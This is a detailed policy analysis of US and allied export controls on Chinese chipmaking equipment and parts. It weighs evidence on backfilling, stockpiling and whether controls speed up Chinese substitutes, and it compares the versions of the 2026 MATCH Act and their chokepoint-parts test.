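### Will the suppliers' governments act together?

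McGuire thinks they can, and cites the 2022 controls on Russia, which Washington applied worldwide while exempting each country that adopted the same restrictions. The record is poorer for chipmaking equipment, and the best measure of it is sales to restricted Chinese companies.

The House Select Committee obtained sales data from the five largest toolmakers for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024. It counted a Chinese company as restricted if the company, or a known affiliate, was on the Entity List or on one of two other US government lists, which concern investment and links to the military. The figures below cover companies that were already restricted at the time of the sale.

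| Seller | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US) | about $1.8 billion | $0.79 billion |
| ASML (Netherlands) and Tokyo Electron (Japan) | under $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion |

The committee reports that sales to restricted buyers fell 56 percent for the American companies and more than tripled for the Dutch and Japanese companies. The 2022 figures follow from these changes. American sales to these buyers therefore fell by about $1 billion, while Dutch and Japanese sales rose by at least $2.8 billion.

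Much of the 2024 total isn't backfilling. ASML accounts for $2.98 billion of it, and no American company sells a competing scanner. The list of restricted buyers also grew. The memory maker YMTC joined the Entity List in December 2022, so an identical sale to YMTC could count in 2024 but not in 2022. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is better evidence of backfilling, since the company competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam.

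American companies found other routes too. Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same year, its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025, including those not yet restricted at the time of sale, rose by $2 billion. CSIS found that American toolmakers' sales in China were 1.1 times US exports of such equipment to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. The 2024 ratio implies that roughly two thirds of what these companies sold in China came from factories outside the United States. Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift was a legal way around controls that covered only shipments from the United States.

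ASML and Tokyo Electron showed some signs of restraint in the first months of 2025, selling less to restricted buyers than in 2024 even though US law mostly did not require it. The committee could not tell whether this would last.

All of these figures are for machines and service, and there is no comparable count for subcomponents. Agreement on controls should be easiest for projection optics, where one German company already sells only to ASML. It will be much harder for encoders and lasers, whose makers would lose sales and whose governments have so far declined to control them.

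### Does a ban reduce what arrives?

The most careful evidence comes from a 2007 US rule that required a licence to export certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a change made while the rule was being drafted. The first draft covered 77 categories of goods, but officials dropped 18 after companies objected and controlled the other 59.

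The dropped categories make a natural comparison group. Liu and colleagues used customs records to compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, and measured how the gap between the two groups changed. This difference-in-differences design removes any trend that affects both groups equally, such as a recession or a general rise in subsidies.

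The firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Their total imports of these goods fell by 55.4 percent, so foreign competitors did not make up the loss. This result is encouraging for supporters of controls because the United States had acted alone.

This finding may not apply to every part of a scanner. In 2007, officials dropped categories partly because other countries sold the goods. The goods they kept controlling were therefore harder to replace than average, much like the chokepoint parts that some members of Congress now want to control.

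Research on more recent controls is less encouraging. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) summarises work by Crosignani and colleagues on Chinese companies that lost American suppliers after the US government put the companies on an export control list. The companies offset the loss by forming new relationships with Chinese and other foreign suppliers.

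A buyer can also switch to a slightly worse product. Once Dutch restrictions covered ASML's best immersion machines, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero. Orders for the older 1980i, which remained legal for most buyers, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Overall, more immersion scanners reached China than before the restrictions.

Expecting a ban can lead chipmakers to import more. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" the equipment and spare parts they had bought so quickly. A Lam executive described similar "inventory stocking" the next month. CSIS infers that many of these machines had not yet been installed.

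Parts are even easier to stockpile. A toolmaker that plans to build 20 scanners a year needs only 100 lasers for five years of production, and they would fit in one warehouse. Some parts age in storage, and the company may change its design before using them. Still, a year of public debate before a parts ban would give a small manufacturer plenty of time to stock up.

### Do fewer parts mean fewer chips?

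China's most advanced chipmaking has fallen further behind. According to McGuire, it was two generations behind Intel, Samsung and TSMC in 2019 and three by late 2025. In his Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) notes that SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018. He thinks Chinese chipmakers might be at or near parity with the leaders if the order had gone through, whereas SMIC has been stuck at 7 nm for years.

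That is strong evidence that denying a machine can work, but there is little evidence in it about whether denying parts works, because SMIC never received the machine and no Chinese company could have built one from components.

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China now makes differ by a factor of three:

- Sources told Nikkei in February 2026 that output at 7 nm and better was under 20,000 wafers a month. China aimed for 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).
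- Improve the News Foundation's *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm-class logic chips*, a collection of press quotations, includes a claim that SMIC alone had reached 60,000 a month by late 2025 and would double that by the end of 2026.

The lower estimate is better sourced and fits better with the shortage that Chinese chip designers describe. In July 2026, 15 of them were competing for SMIC's 7 nm production, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), which describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. A second producer, Hua Hong, may help a little. It is expected to make enough working chips for small-scale production by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

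SMIC publishes no yields for these processes, and there is no well-sourced public estimate for 2026. The journalist Anton Shilov, quoted by the Improve the News Foundation, wrote in December 2025 that SMIC's newest process, N+3, could still fit more transistors on a chip without EUV, but only with rapidly rising costs and less and less room for yields to fall.

SMIC's good financial results also do not show whether the controls are slowing Chinese chipmaking. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026, with its factories at 93.7 percent of capacity. Revenue rose again to $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with 90.8 percent coming from Chinese customers. But *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) attributes the better-than-expected sales to power, specialty memory and controller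 chips, none of which need a 7 nm process. Sanctions have also made it hard for some of SMIC's customers to buy elsewhere, so it could earn record profits even if the controls were holding back its best chips.

Output of finished AI chips is just as uncertain. The House Select Committee collected three estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend processors. The US government expected no more than 200,000, and press reports suggested the equivalent of 250,000 of the best model. An outside analysis put the figure as high as 800,000 because of a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, but only about 300,000 for 2026 if that memory remained scarce. American companies were on course for more than 14 million AI chips in 2025.

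A lack of scanner parts explains almost none of this shortfall. SMIC prints its advanced chips on ASML machines, and China has plenty of them. Making 100,000 wafers a month would take about 80 immersion scanners, assuming, as before, 116 exposures per wafer and 70 percent uptime. China bought more than 80 in 2024 alone, though finer processes would need more scanners.

A parts ban could reduce chip output in the near term by making China's ASML machines harder to repair. McGuire mentions the memory maker Fujian Jinhua, which nearly went out of business after the US government put it on the Entity List in 2018. But Fujian Jinhua lost American machines, parts and support all at once, and it had no established production line. A ban on parts for Chinese-built scanners would affect chip output only once fabs start to rely on those scanners, which SMIC hopes to do from 2027.

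### Does denial speed up Chinese substitutes?

After ASML's results in October 2026, its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the MATCH Act, the American bill on chipmaking tools, would speed up the development of competing Chinese technology. Zhang (2026) relays the remark from Reuters in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the state-run Global Times. ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, had given a similar warning in May.

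Some people who don't sell chipmaking machines agree. Liu and colleagues quote the China analyst Dan Wang, who judged in early 2025 that American restrictions had on balance accelerated Chinese innovation.

The argument is most convincing when applied to customers. For twenty years the Chinese state funded toolmakers, but it could not easily make fabs use Chinese machines while ASML's were on sale. A ban immediately gives fabs a reason to use them. Similarly, a Chinese toolmaker that can buy a Japanese laser has little reason to help a Chinese laser company fix its faults. Once the Chinese supplier is good enough, the foreign company may never win the customer back, and its government loses its leverage too.

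YMTC shows how strongly companies can react. According to CSIS, it began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its factories. More than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time, and YMTC formed several new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

The usual reply is that China wanted its own equipment industry long before the controls. A 2006 national plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and detailed targets followed in 2015. The Chinese state gave Naura, a leading toolmaker, $1.3 billion in 2021, the year before the broad American controls. China also came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without American export controls to provoke it. Bernstein's review suggests that the difficulty of the technology predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls does.

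CSIS also looked at research spending by the eight largest Chinese toolmakers with public accounts. Spending grew very quickly both before and after the 2022 controls, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021, which is hard to reconcile with a boom caused by the controls. CSIS adds that the companies may already have been taking in about as much money as they could use.

This reply answers the claim that China would have eased its push for self-sufficiency if Washington had left it alone. It is weaker against the argument about customers, because a government can want self-sufficiency for decades while its fabs keep buying from ASML. The spending data also leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking affiliates, the companies that matter most for scanners.

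YMTC's campaign supports both sides of the argument. No significant American control applied to the company in 2019, so it was acting out of fear of one. If fear is enough, much of the push towards Chinese parts has already happened, and selling parts freely from now on would not undo it. CSIS concludes that partial controls bring nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones and comparatively few of the benefits. That seems right for companies that already expect the worst, but less convincing for Japanese lasers and encoders, which Chinese toolmakers can still buy and apparently do.

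Equipment makers have a financial interest in this debate. China provided 36 percent of ASML's sales in 2024, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. In July 2024, however, Dassen assured investors that ASML's forecasts depend on how many wafers the world needs, wherever the fabs are. That is compatible with large sales to China, but it makes it harder to argue that losing China would leave ASML short of research money. American toolmakers would benefit in one respect from stricter allied rules, which would stop Tokyo Electron from taking their customers.

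A ban could also delay China's production of scanners while speeding up its development of parts. Nobody has the data to estimate these effects, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose China would build 20 immersion scanners a year with foreign parts, and a ban cuts this to eight for five years, after which better Chinese parts raise production to 30. After five years, China would have 60 fewer scanners than without the ban, and it would need another six years to catch up. Someone who thinks the next five years will decide who leads in AI would accept that outcome, while someone worried about the late 2030s might not.

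### What econometric studies have found

Liu and colleagues give the acceleration argument its best statistical support. After the 2007 rule, firms that had imported the controlled goods raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent relative to the comparison group. The increase covered unrelated technologies as well as the controlled ones. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies.

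The finding about suppliers is the most relevant to parts, because a Chinese maker of lasers or lenses would be in the same position. However, a company that patents a laser may still be unable to make a reliable one. The 2007 rule also concerned military use across many industries, and China's economy was then growing exceptionally fast.

Studies of the Entity List disagree. Albertson and colleagues used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent, but the firms survived, and measures that predict bankruptcy hardly changed. The method cannot detect whether a listed firm moved some of its business to a new company under another name, so part of the lost revenue may have stayed with the same owners.

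Results on research spending point in several directions:

- *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* compares listed and unlisted manufacturers on the Chinese stock market. Research intensity rose by 16.58 percent in the year after a listing.
- Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, use companies on the mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and find more patent applications and more research spending.
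- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, match each sanctioned firm with a similar one for 2015 to 2022. They find no increase in either research spending or intensity.

Research based on PATSTAT, an international patent database, even finds that listing reduces the number and quality of a firm's patents.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies measure. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by sales. If a firm's sales fall by 14 percent and its research spending stays the same, its research intensity rises by about 16 percent. Since Albertson and colleagues found a much larger fall in revenue, a rise in intensity on its own is weak evidence of acceleration. Samples of listed companies also leave out private firms like SiCarrier.

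*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a conference poster, looks at suppliers instead. When the US government listed a Chinese company, the shares of its American suppliers did 2.93 percent worse than expected from the market's movements, and those of its Chinese suppliers did 3.48 percent better. Investors evidently expected Chinese suppliers to gain orders. The poster finds that state-owned firms led the increase in innovation, while Liu and colleagues found it mainly in firms that the state did not own. The difference may reflect changes in Chinese industrial policy between 2007 and the recent listings.

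None of these studies separates the effect of losing parts from that of losing whole machines. The 2007 study uses broad customs categories that combine machinery with its parts, and an Entity List restriction covers everything a company buys from the United States. The studies measure the effect of losing American goods in general, mostly in industries far from lithography.

### Too many changes at once

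Even a study limited to Chinese toolmakers would have trouble isolating the effect of a parts ban, because many other changes in the same few years affected what the toolmakers could build or how many machines their customers wanted.

| Change | Toolmakers' ability to build machines | Demand for Chinese machines |
|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on parts and expertise for toolmakers, from 2022 | lower | little direct effect |
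| Restrictions on foreign machines, from 2019 | little direct effect | higher |
| US restrictions on AI chips, from 2022 | little direct effect | higher, because China needs more of its own chips |
| State funding, including $48 billion in the latest round of the national chip fund | higher | higher |
| Stockpiling of foreign machines, especially in 2023 and 2024 | little direct effect | lower for a time |
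| Requirement that half the equipment for new capacity be Chinese, from late 2025 | little direct effect | higher |

Rising sales at Chinese toolmakers would not show that the acceleration argument is right, because the ban on foreign machines and the purchasing requirement could raise sales even while a parts ban made every Chinese machine worse. SMIC's long stay at 7 nm does not show that a parts ban works either, because the lack of EUV machines is enough to explain it.

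The slowdown in toolmakers' research spending after 2021 is also hard to interpret, because the data fit three explanations. CSIS offers two: the controls cut the companies off from foreign help, or their customers were busy buying foreign machines while they still could. The third is that very high growth rates usually fall as companies get larger.

### Comparing denied parts with parts still on sale

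Because the controls are incomplete, they offer one way to separate these causes. Since 2022, Chinese toolmakers have lost legal access to American subcomponents, but they can still buy many Japanese and European ones. The ban should therefore have caused a shortage of parts that only American companies make well, and changed little for parts that Japanese companies make equally well. Subsidies, purchasing rules and the bans on machines affected the makers of both kinds of parts.

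A researcher could follow both groups of parts from 2018 onwards and record how many the toolmakers imported, how many they bought in China, and how well the Chinese versions worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that toolmakers need 100 of each part every year:

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Denied part | 90 imported, 10 Chinese | 20 imported, 40 Chinese |
| Part still on sale | 90 imported, 10 Chinese | 70 imported, 30 Chinese |

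Chinese production rose by 30 for the denied part and by 20 for the part still on sale, so the ban accounts for only 10 of the 30, and other policies presumably account for the rest. Total supply of the denied part fell from 100 to 60, while supply of the other part stayed at 100. In this case the ban sped up substitution a little and caused a large shortage. If Chinese production of the denied part had risen to 80, there would be no shortage, and Dassen would have a much better case.

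Parts that only American companies make well are probably also the hardest for China to copy, so slow progress on them might have nothing to do with the ban. The study would have to compare parts of similar difficulty, or at least check that Chinese suppliers had been improving at similar rates before 2022. A toolmaker might also move engineers from a part it can still buy to one it can't, which would make the ban seem to stimulate the industry as a whole more than it did. And after YMTC's example, Chinese companies may already be replacing Japanese parts because they expect to lose them.

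A shortage of one part can also reduce purchases of all the others. A toolmaker without lenses has no use for more lasers, even if Japan would sell them. The study would therefore need to count finished machines as well as parts, and ideally the wafers those machines print.

Ordinary trade statistics are too coarse for this because they rarely distinguish a part for a scanner from a similar part for something else. The suppliers' own sales records would be much better. The House Select Committee obtained three years of sales data from five toolmakers in an 11-month investigation. A similar request to the main American and Japanese subcomponent suppliers would be a reasonable next step.

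## The MATCH Act and the dispute over chokepoint parts

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which Congress may soon pass, would require the US government to identify the foreign parts that China cannot replace. It would bar the sale of those parts, and of the most important machines, to nearly every buyer in China. If the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries did not adopt the same ban within months, the US would impose it on their companies.

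Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 2. Members of Congress had asked for something similar in their letter of February 2026, which concerned whatever China "cannot produce indigenously". Taken literally, that standard would let ASML sell immersion scanners freely, because Chinese companies have now built a few. The bill has a more useful standard, which compares Chinese products with the best on the market.

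### The test and the parts named for review

The term "key chokepoint" comes from a rewritten version dated April 20, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). A chipmaking machine, or a component for one, counts as key chokepoint equipment if it meets two conditions:

1. It is subject to US export regulations, or the government could make it so.
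2. Officials determine that "no country of concern produces [it] in high volume and with capabilities comparable to" the global market leader's product. The countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The substitute also names six kinds of part that officials would have to consider.

| Part | What it does | Use in lithography |
|---|---|---|
| DUV light sources | produce the light that prints the pattern | yes |
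| Certain optics | shape and focus light | yes, and in inspection tools |
| Certain lasers | produce DUV light, or heat the tin in an EUV source | yes, and in inspection tools |
| Electrostatic chucks | hold a wafer flat with an electric charge | in EUV scanners, but mostly in etching and deposition |
| Certain radio-frequency power generators | supply the energy that turns a gas into plasma | no, mainly etching and deposition |
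| Impedance matching networks | stop that energy from reflecting back to the generator | no, mainly etching and deposition |

The lithography parts on the list are the ones Chinese toolmakers are known to lack. The list does not include wafer stages, immersion hoods or position encoders, though officials could add them.

A place on this list does not settle whether a part is a chokepoint. Officials have to assess "what, if any" equipment and components meet the test, so in principle they could find that none of the six does. In practice it would be hard to leave one out. They would have to explain their method to Congress and certify that the US government "has no information indicating" that the part qualifies. A single intelligence report about an unreliable Chinese laser would make that difficult to sign. (The clause refers to the wrong paragraphs of the bill, which might give a reluctant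 official a way out.)

### From a review to American law

If the substitute became law on January 1, 2027, the Commerce and State departments, in coordination with Defense and Energy, would have until April 1 to review which items are chokepoints. Meanwhile, if a Japanese company made lasers for immersion scanners, American diplomats would ask Japan to require a licence to export them to anywhere in China, with a presumption of denial.

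By August 29, officials would have to certify to Congress that the allies had adopted the controls, or list the countries that had not. They could extend this deadline once, to October 28, if Japan was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". If Japan still had not acted, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to the laser. The department could lift those rules if Japan adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if Japan weakened its own.

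The bill would use stricter forms of the de minimis rule and the FDPR to bring foreign products under American law. A covered item would fall under American law if it contained any controlled American content or a chip. Almost any laser would meet the chip condition because of its control electronics. For a bare lens element, which is only polished glass, the government would need some other American link, such as the equipment used to make it.

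The government could also restrict the use of American parts. For example, it could forbid the use of Cymer's American lasers in any scanner bound for China, without claiming jurisdiction over the Dutch scanner itself. ASML could try to use Japanese lasers instead, but the bill would restrict those too.

Besides the chokepoint test, the bill has a separate rule for certain Chinese facilities, including advanced fabs and every facility of a Chinese toolmaker. It would ban sales to them of any item that the US government can bring under its law, whether or not China makes a good version. The ban would therefore stop sales of an ordinary Japanese encoder to SMEE and to Aishengna, the state-backed company behind the new immersion scanners, even if no official had put Aishengna on a list. An unrelated Chinese factory could still buy the same encoder, unless officials found the encoder to be a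 chokepoint part.

For ordinary parts, this rule would probably do more than the chokepoint test. It closes the main gap in the American control on toolmaking, which leaves out EAR99 parts, and it binds allied suppliers too. But it applies only when the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer is a toolmaker.

### Three texts from April

A U.S. Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), appeared between the two House texts. Republican Pete Ricketts introduced it on April 13 with Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and two others.

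| | House bill, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 | House substitute, April 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the review | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for the allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Deadline with a waiver | 240 days | 240 days | 300 days |
| "Comparable" and volume | undefined | defined | undefined |
| Date for judging China's ability | day of enactment | day of enactment | none fixed |
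| Parts named for review | none | none | six kinds |
| Servicing at restricted factories | licence, with a policy of denial | licence, with a policy of denial | licence |
| Expiry | after five years | none | after five years |

All three would cover every immersion scanner, including models not accurate enough to fall under current American and Dutch controls. The House and Senate bills also name certain etching and deposition tools. The substitute drops those tools from the mandatory list, but officials could put them back after the review.

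The versions of the MATCH Act treat parts differently. Under the original House bill, if an ally did not cooperate, the American ban would cover restricted equipment "and components therefor" from that country. Read literally, that phrase includes every component of an immersion scanner, even the fasteners. It is the closest Congress has come to controlling all subcomponents countrywide. The Senate bill lacks the phrase, so it covers a component only if the component itself passes the chokepoint test or falls under one of the entries the bill names.

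The substitute is ambiguous about which parts it covers. It automatically includes parts "incorporated into" equipment that needs a licence and faces a presumption of denial. That could mean every part of such a machine, or only the parts that need a licence themselves. The grammar slightly favours the second reading, which would cover far fewer parts. A court or the Commerce Department would have to settle the question.

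The Senate bill is also broader in one respect, because it omits the word "controlled". It counts all American content, while the House texts count only "controlled" American content, as the existing de minimis rule does. A Dutch scanner with an American EAR99 pump and no controlled American parts would meet the Senate's condition but not the corresponding condition in the House texts. This difference might matter little, because the scanner's chips would bring it under American law anyway.

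The substitute covers any Chinese "producer or manufacturer" of chipmaking equipment. The two original bills also cover developers and companies that have joint development agreements with toolmakers. A start-up that has not yet sold its first scanner is clearly a developer but only arguably a producer. Beijing RSLaser and Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which make parts, would be easier to cover under the original bills.

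The substitute requires a licence for servicing but does not direct officials to refuse it. But an annual certification must state that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which may mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports. All three texts use the same very broad definition of servicing. It includes remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on best practice, so ASML could not avoid the controls by supporting its customers in China remotely.

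The choice between 150 and 240 days matters because allied governments need time to change their rules. After the understanding of January 2023, Japan's controls took about six months to come into force and the Dutch ones about seven, although both governments had already agreed to act. A 150-day deadline would have been too short for either. The allies would also learn the results of the American review only partway through the period. If officials used all the time allowed for the review, the allies would have 90 days to respond under the original bills and 150 under the substitute. The longer deadline is more realistic, but it gives Chinese buyers another three months to stock up.

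### Who decides what is comparable?

Officials at the Commerce and State departments would judge whether a Chinese product meets the standard. The House texts do not define "comparable" or "high volume", and the substitute asks officials to work out a method during the review. That may be unavoidable, since the US government does not seem to have an inventory of critical components. But a review of 60 or 90 days leaves little time to choose a method, collect evidence and assess thousands of parts.

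Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool has comparable capabilities if advanced chipmakers from outside the countries of concern would prefer it to the market leader's tool for high-volume manufacturing, or be indifferent between the two. They would weigh cost, throughput, reliability, precision and "any other relevant factors". China produces a tool in sufficient volume if the country can meet 75 percent of current demand from the countries of concern.

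This is a sensible way to compare scanners. It is clear without laboratory tests that TSMC would not buy a Chinese immersion scanner today. It works less well for parts, because chipmakers usually don't choose the encoder inside a scanner. Engineers at ASML or Nikon are the ones who could compare encoders, but the definition doesn't mention them.

The definition also holds Chinese parts to a stricter standard than a chipmaker under embargo would. Suppose a Chinese laser needs replacing twice as often as a Japanese one. TSMC would refuse it, so the Japanese laser would remain a chokepoint part. SMIC might accept the extra stoppages and make its chips with the Chinese laser anyway. The ban would then cost the Japanese supplier its sales and make Chinese production somewhat less reliable, while officials continued to say that China could not make the part. Foreign chipmakers might also avoid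 a good Chinese tool for fear of American sanctions, and the phrase "other relevant factors" is broad enough to include that.

The 75 percent rule is clearer, but whether China meets it depends on what officials count as demand. China bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, so Chinese companies would have to make about 68 a year to meet it, far more than the 20 they hope to build in 2027. Those 20 scanners would need 20 lasers, and a Chinese laser company could meet 75 percent of that demand by making 15. If officials also counted replacement lasers for the 300 or so ASML machines in China, 15 would probably be far too few. If Chinese buyers stockpiled by ordering three years' supply at once, current demand would triple and China would seem less self-sufficient.

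Neither condition measures how much a part matters. There must be many cables and valves that China does not make as well as the market leader, but whose absence would delay a scanner by only a few weeks. The substitute asks officials to look for chokepoints that "warrant export controls to safeguard the national security", which gives them some discretion to leave such parts out. Unless they used it, the list could include almost every part.

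### When China learns to make a part

Under the original House and Senate bills, officials would base each annual review on what China could make on the day the bill became law. A laser that was a chokepoint in 2027 would still count as one in 2030, even if Beijing RSLaser sold an equally good one by then. The substitute drops the fixed date, so officials could remove a part once China had caught up. It would be harder for them to remove items that the bill includes automatically, such as those in entry 3B001.

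A fixed date is simpler, and with one, a Chinese company couldn't get a control lifted by exaggerating its progress. But a fixed date would keep American and Japanese suppliers out of the market even after the ban had stopped slowing Chinese companies down. The Chinese supplier would then have its home market to itself and could use the profits to compete abroad.

With a moving date, foreign suppliers could return just as the Chinese product became competitive, making it harder for the Chinese company to recover its investment. This is the better rule in theory, but it creates odd incentives. A Japanese laser maker that wanted its customers back would have to persuade Washington that its Chinese rival's lasers were competitive, while the rival would benefit from not disclosing how good they were. The substitute lets companies submit information confidentially, and much of what officials received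 would come from firms with a financial stake in the decision.

Officials would also be reluctant to remove a part from the list on thin evidence, because removing one by mistake would embarrass them more than keeping a useless control for another year. So I expect the list would grow more easily than it would shrink, even with annual reviews.

### Would a list tell Beijing what to fund?

A public list of chokepoint parts would show the Chinese state which parts to learn to make. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this. Under the Senate bill, officials would give the list to congressional committees and tell the public only that they had done so. Under the substitute, part of the report could be classified.

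The list could not stay secret for long, because suppliers must know which parts are banned to comply. The Commerce Department would have to publish regulations by the deadline for the allies. The substitute also requires the department to write to the heads of companies that produce chokepoint equipment and components, including companies in China and other countries of concern.

Publishing the names of the best-known parts would reveal very little. Huawei's investment funds had invested in Chinese lasers and projection lenses years before the bill existed, and Chinese toolmakers know which parts they import. Naming an obscure part could reveal more, because a toolmaker may not realise that a certain valve has only one good supplier in the world, or that American officials doubt a Chinese company's claims about its own version. The analysis behind the list is therefore more sensitive than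 the list itself, and a classified annex could protect that analysis.

Stockpiling is a more immediate problem, because a review gives every Chinese buyer a reason to order several years' supply of the part. All three texts mention stockpiling, but officials have to report what they have done to prevent it only if they ask for more time. Nothing restricts purchases during the first 150 or 240 days. Requiring an interim licence for the named parts from the first day of the review would be an obvious improvement.

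### Machines first, or parts at the same time?

Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute would postpone most of these difficulties. They want Congress to restrict whole machines now and components in later legislation, because a buyer who has only parts is still years away from a working scanner. Restricting machines first also has practical advantages. Only two companies make immersion scanners, and officials can count the machines. A ban on machines would not require officials to review thousands of parts, and it would stop the largest flow of lithography capability into China.

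A ban on ASML's scanners would give Chinese fabs a much stronger reason to buy from Aishengna or SMEE, whose machines still use some foreign parts. If those parts were restricted only later, allied suppliers would meanwhile be helping to fill the gap left by the ban. Chinese toolmakers would also have warning and could stockpile parts.

McGuire's preference for restricting both at once is therefore more convincing for sales to toolmakers. Officials would not need to finish a list of chokepoints first, because the rule on toolmakers' factories covers parts of every kind. The American Enterprise Institute's sequence makes more sense for countrywide controls on parts, where a hasty list could harm ordinary trade. Congress could ban machine exports and sales to toolmakers immediately and give officials a year to decide which parts need a countrywide control.

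### Supporters and opponents

Baumgartner describes the aim as keeping the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment from being sold to China". The bills' opening sections also state that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components, and call for a "level global playing field". A level field matters to American toolmakers, which have lost Chinese customers to ASML and Tokyo Electron. The Senate sponsors say a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives for the allies, would be the best and most lasting solution, but none of the three texts provides money for such incentives.

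ASML argues that the restrictions would speed up Chinese competition, and that someone else would service its machines if it left. It also stands to lose sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the amount at risk at up to $9 billion, which looks closer to ASML's whole Chinese business than to what the bill would end. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, while Bank of America's estimate for a complete ban on immersion sales and service was 14–15 percent. The difference includes dry scanners, which would remain legal for many buyers.

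The **Dutch government** objects to the MATCH Act mainly because it wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies export, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, both promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill. Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress. Sjoerdsma arranged an urgent trip to Washington, which The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) describes as a last-minute effort. Two days later, The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026) suggested that the campaign might have come too late.

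The finance minister, Eelco Heinen, argued instead that ASML's exports will not give China a technological advantage. This is true if he means that immersion scanners cannot put Chinese chipmakers ahead of TSMC. But SMIC makes its 7 nm chips on them, and in 2024 the Dutch government itself put older immersion models on its control list because it considered them relevant to advanced chips. The argument about sovereignty is stronger, because the Netherlands has already restricted its most valuable exporter at Washington's request and has good reason to resent a deadline from a foreign legislature.

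The European Commission has taken a similar position. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them unilaterally. The bill begins with consultation but fixes the result in advance, so the allies could negotiate little except timing.

Japan is exposed in more ways than the Netherlands. IO+ says the bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Nikon would lose the right to sell immersion scanners in China, while Canon, which makes only dry scanners, would mostly lose sales to restricted factories. Japanese makers of lasers, encoders and other subsystems could lose more. The Japanese government would have to create an end-use control on parts for toolmakers or let the United States decide which Japanese parts may go to China.

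China denounced the MATCH Act and two other chip bills in July 2026, when members of Congress moved to attach them to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's most obvious means of retaliation is restricting rare earth exports, which won it the suspension of the affiliates rule in 2025. Such a restriction could hurt ASML directly, because a scanner's stages depend on magnets, and strong magnets usually contain rare earths. The suspension runs until January 10, 2027, so if the president signed the MATCH Act in December, the two governments would have to decide whether to renew their truce only weeks later.

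### The bill in December 2026

The MATCH Act was close to becoming law on December 9, 2026. The House had passed its version of the defence bill on July 22, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the negotiated text includes the MATCH Act and that the House could vote that week. The Senate and the president would then still have to approve it.

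Earlier that day, IO+ had reported a warning from Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, that the proposal was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. He expected enough support for some restrictions either way. The release of the text makes a delay less likely, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But if negotiators took the MATCH Act out again, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

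McGuire told Reuters that the negotiated version is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported a few days earlier that the allies would have 150 days to align their controls, as in the original bills. As in the substitute, ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban.

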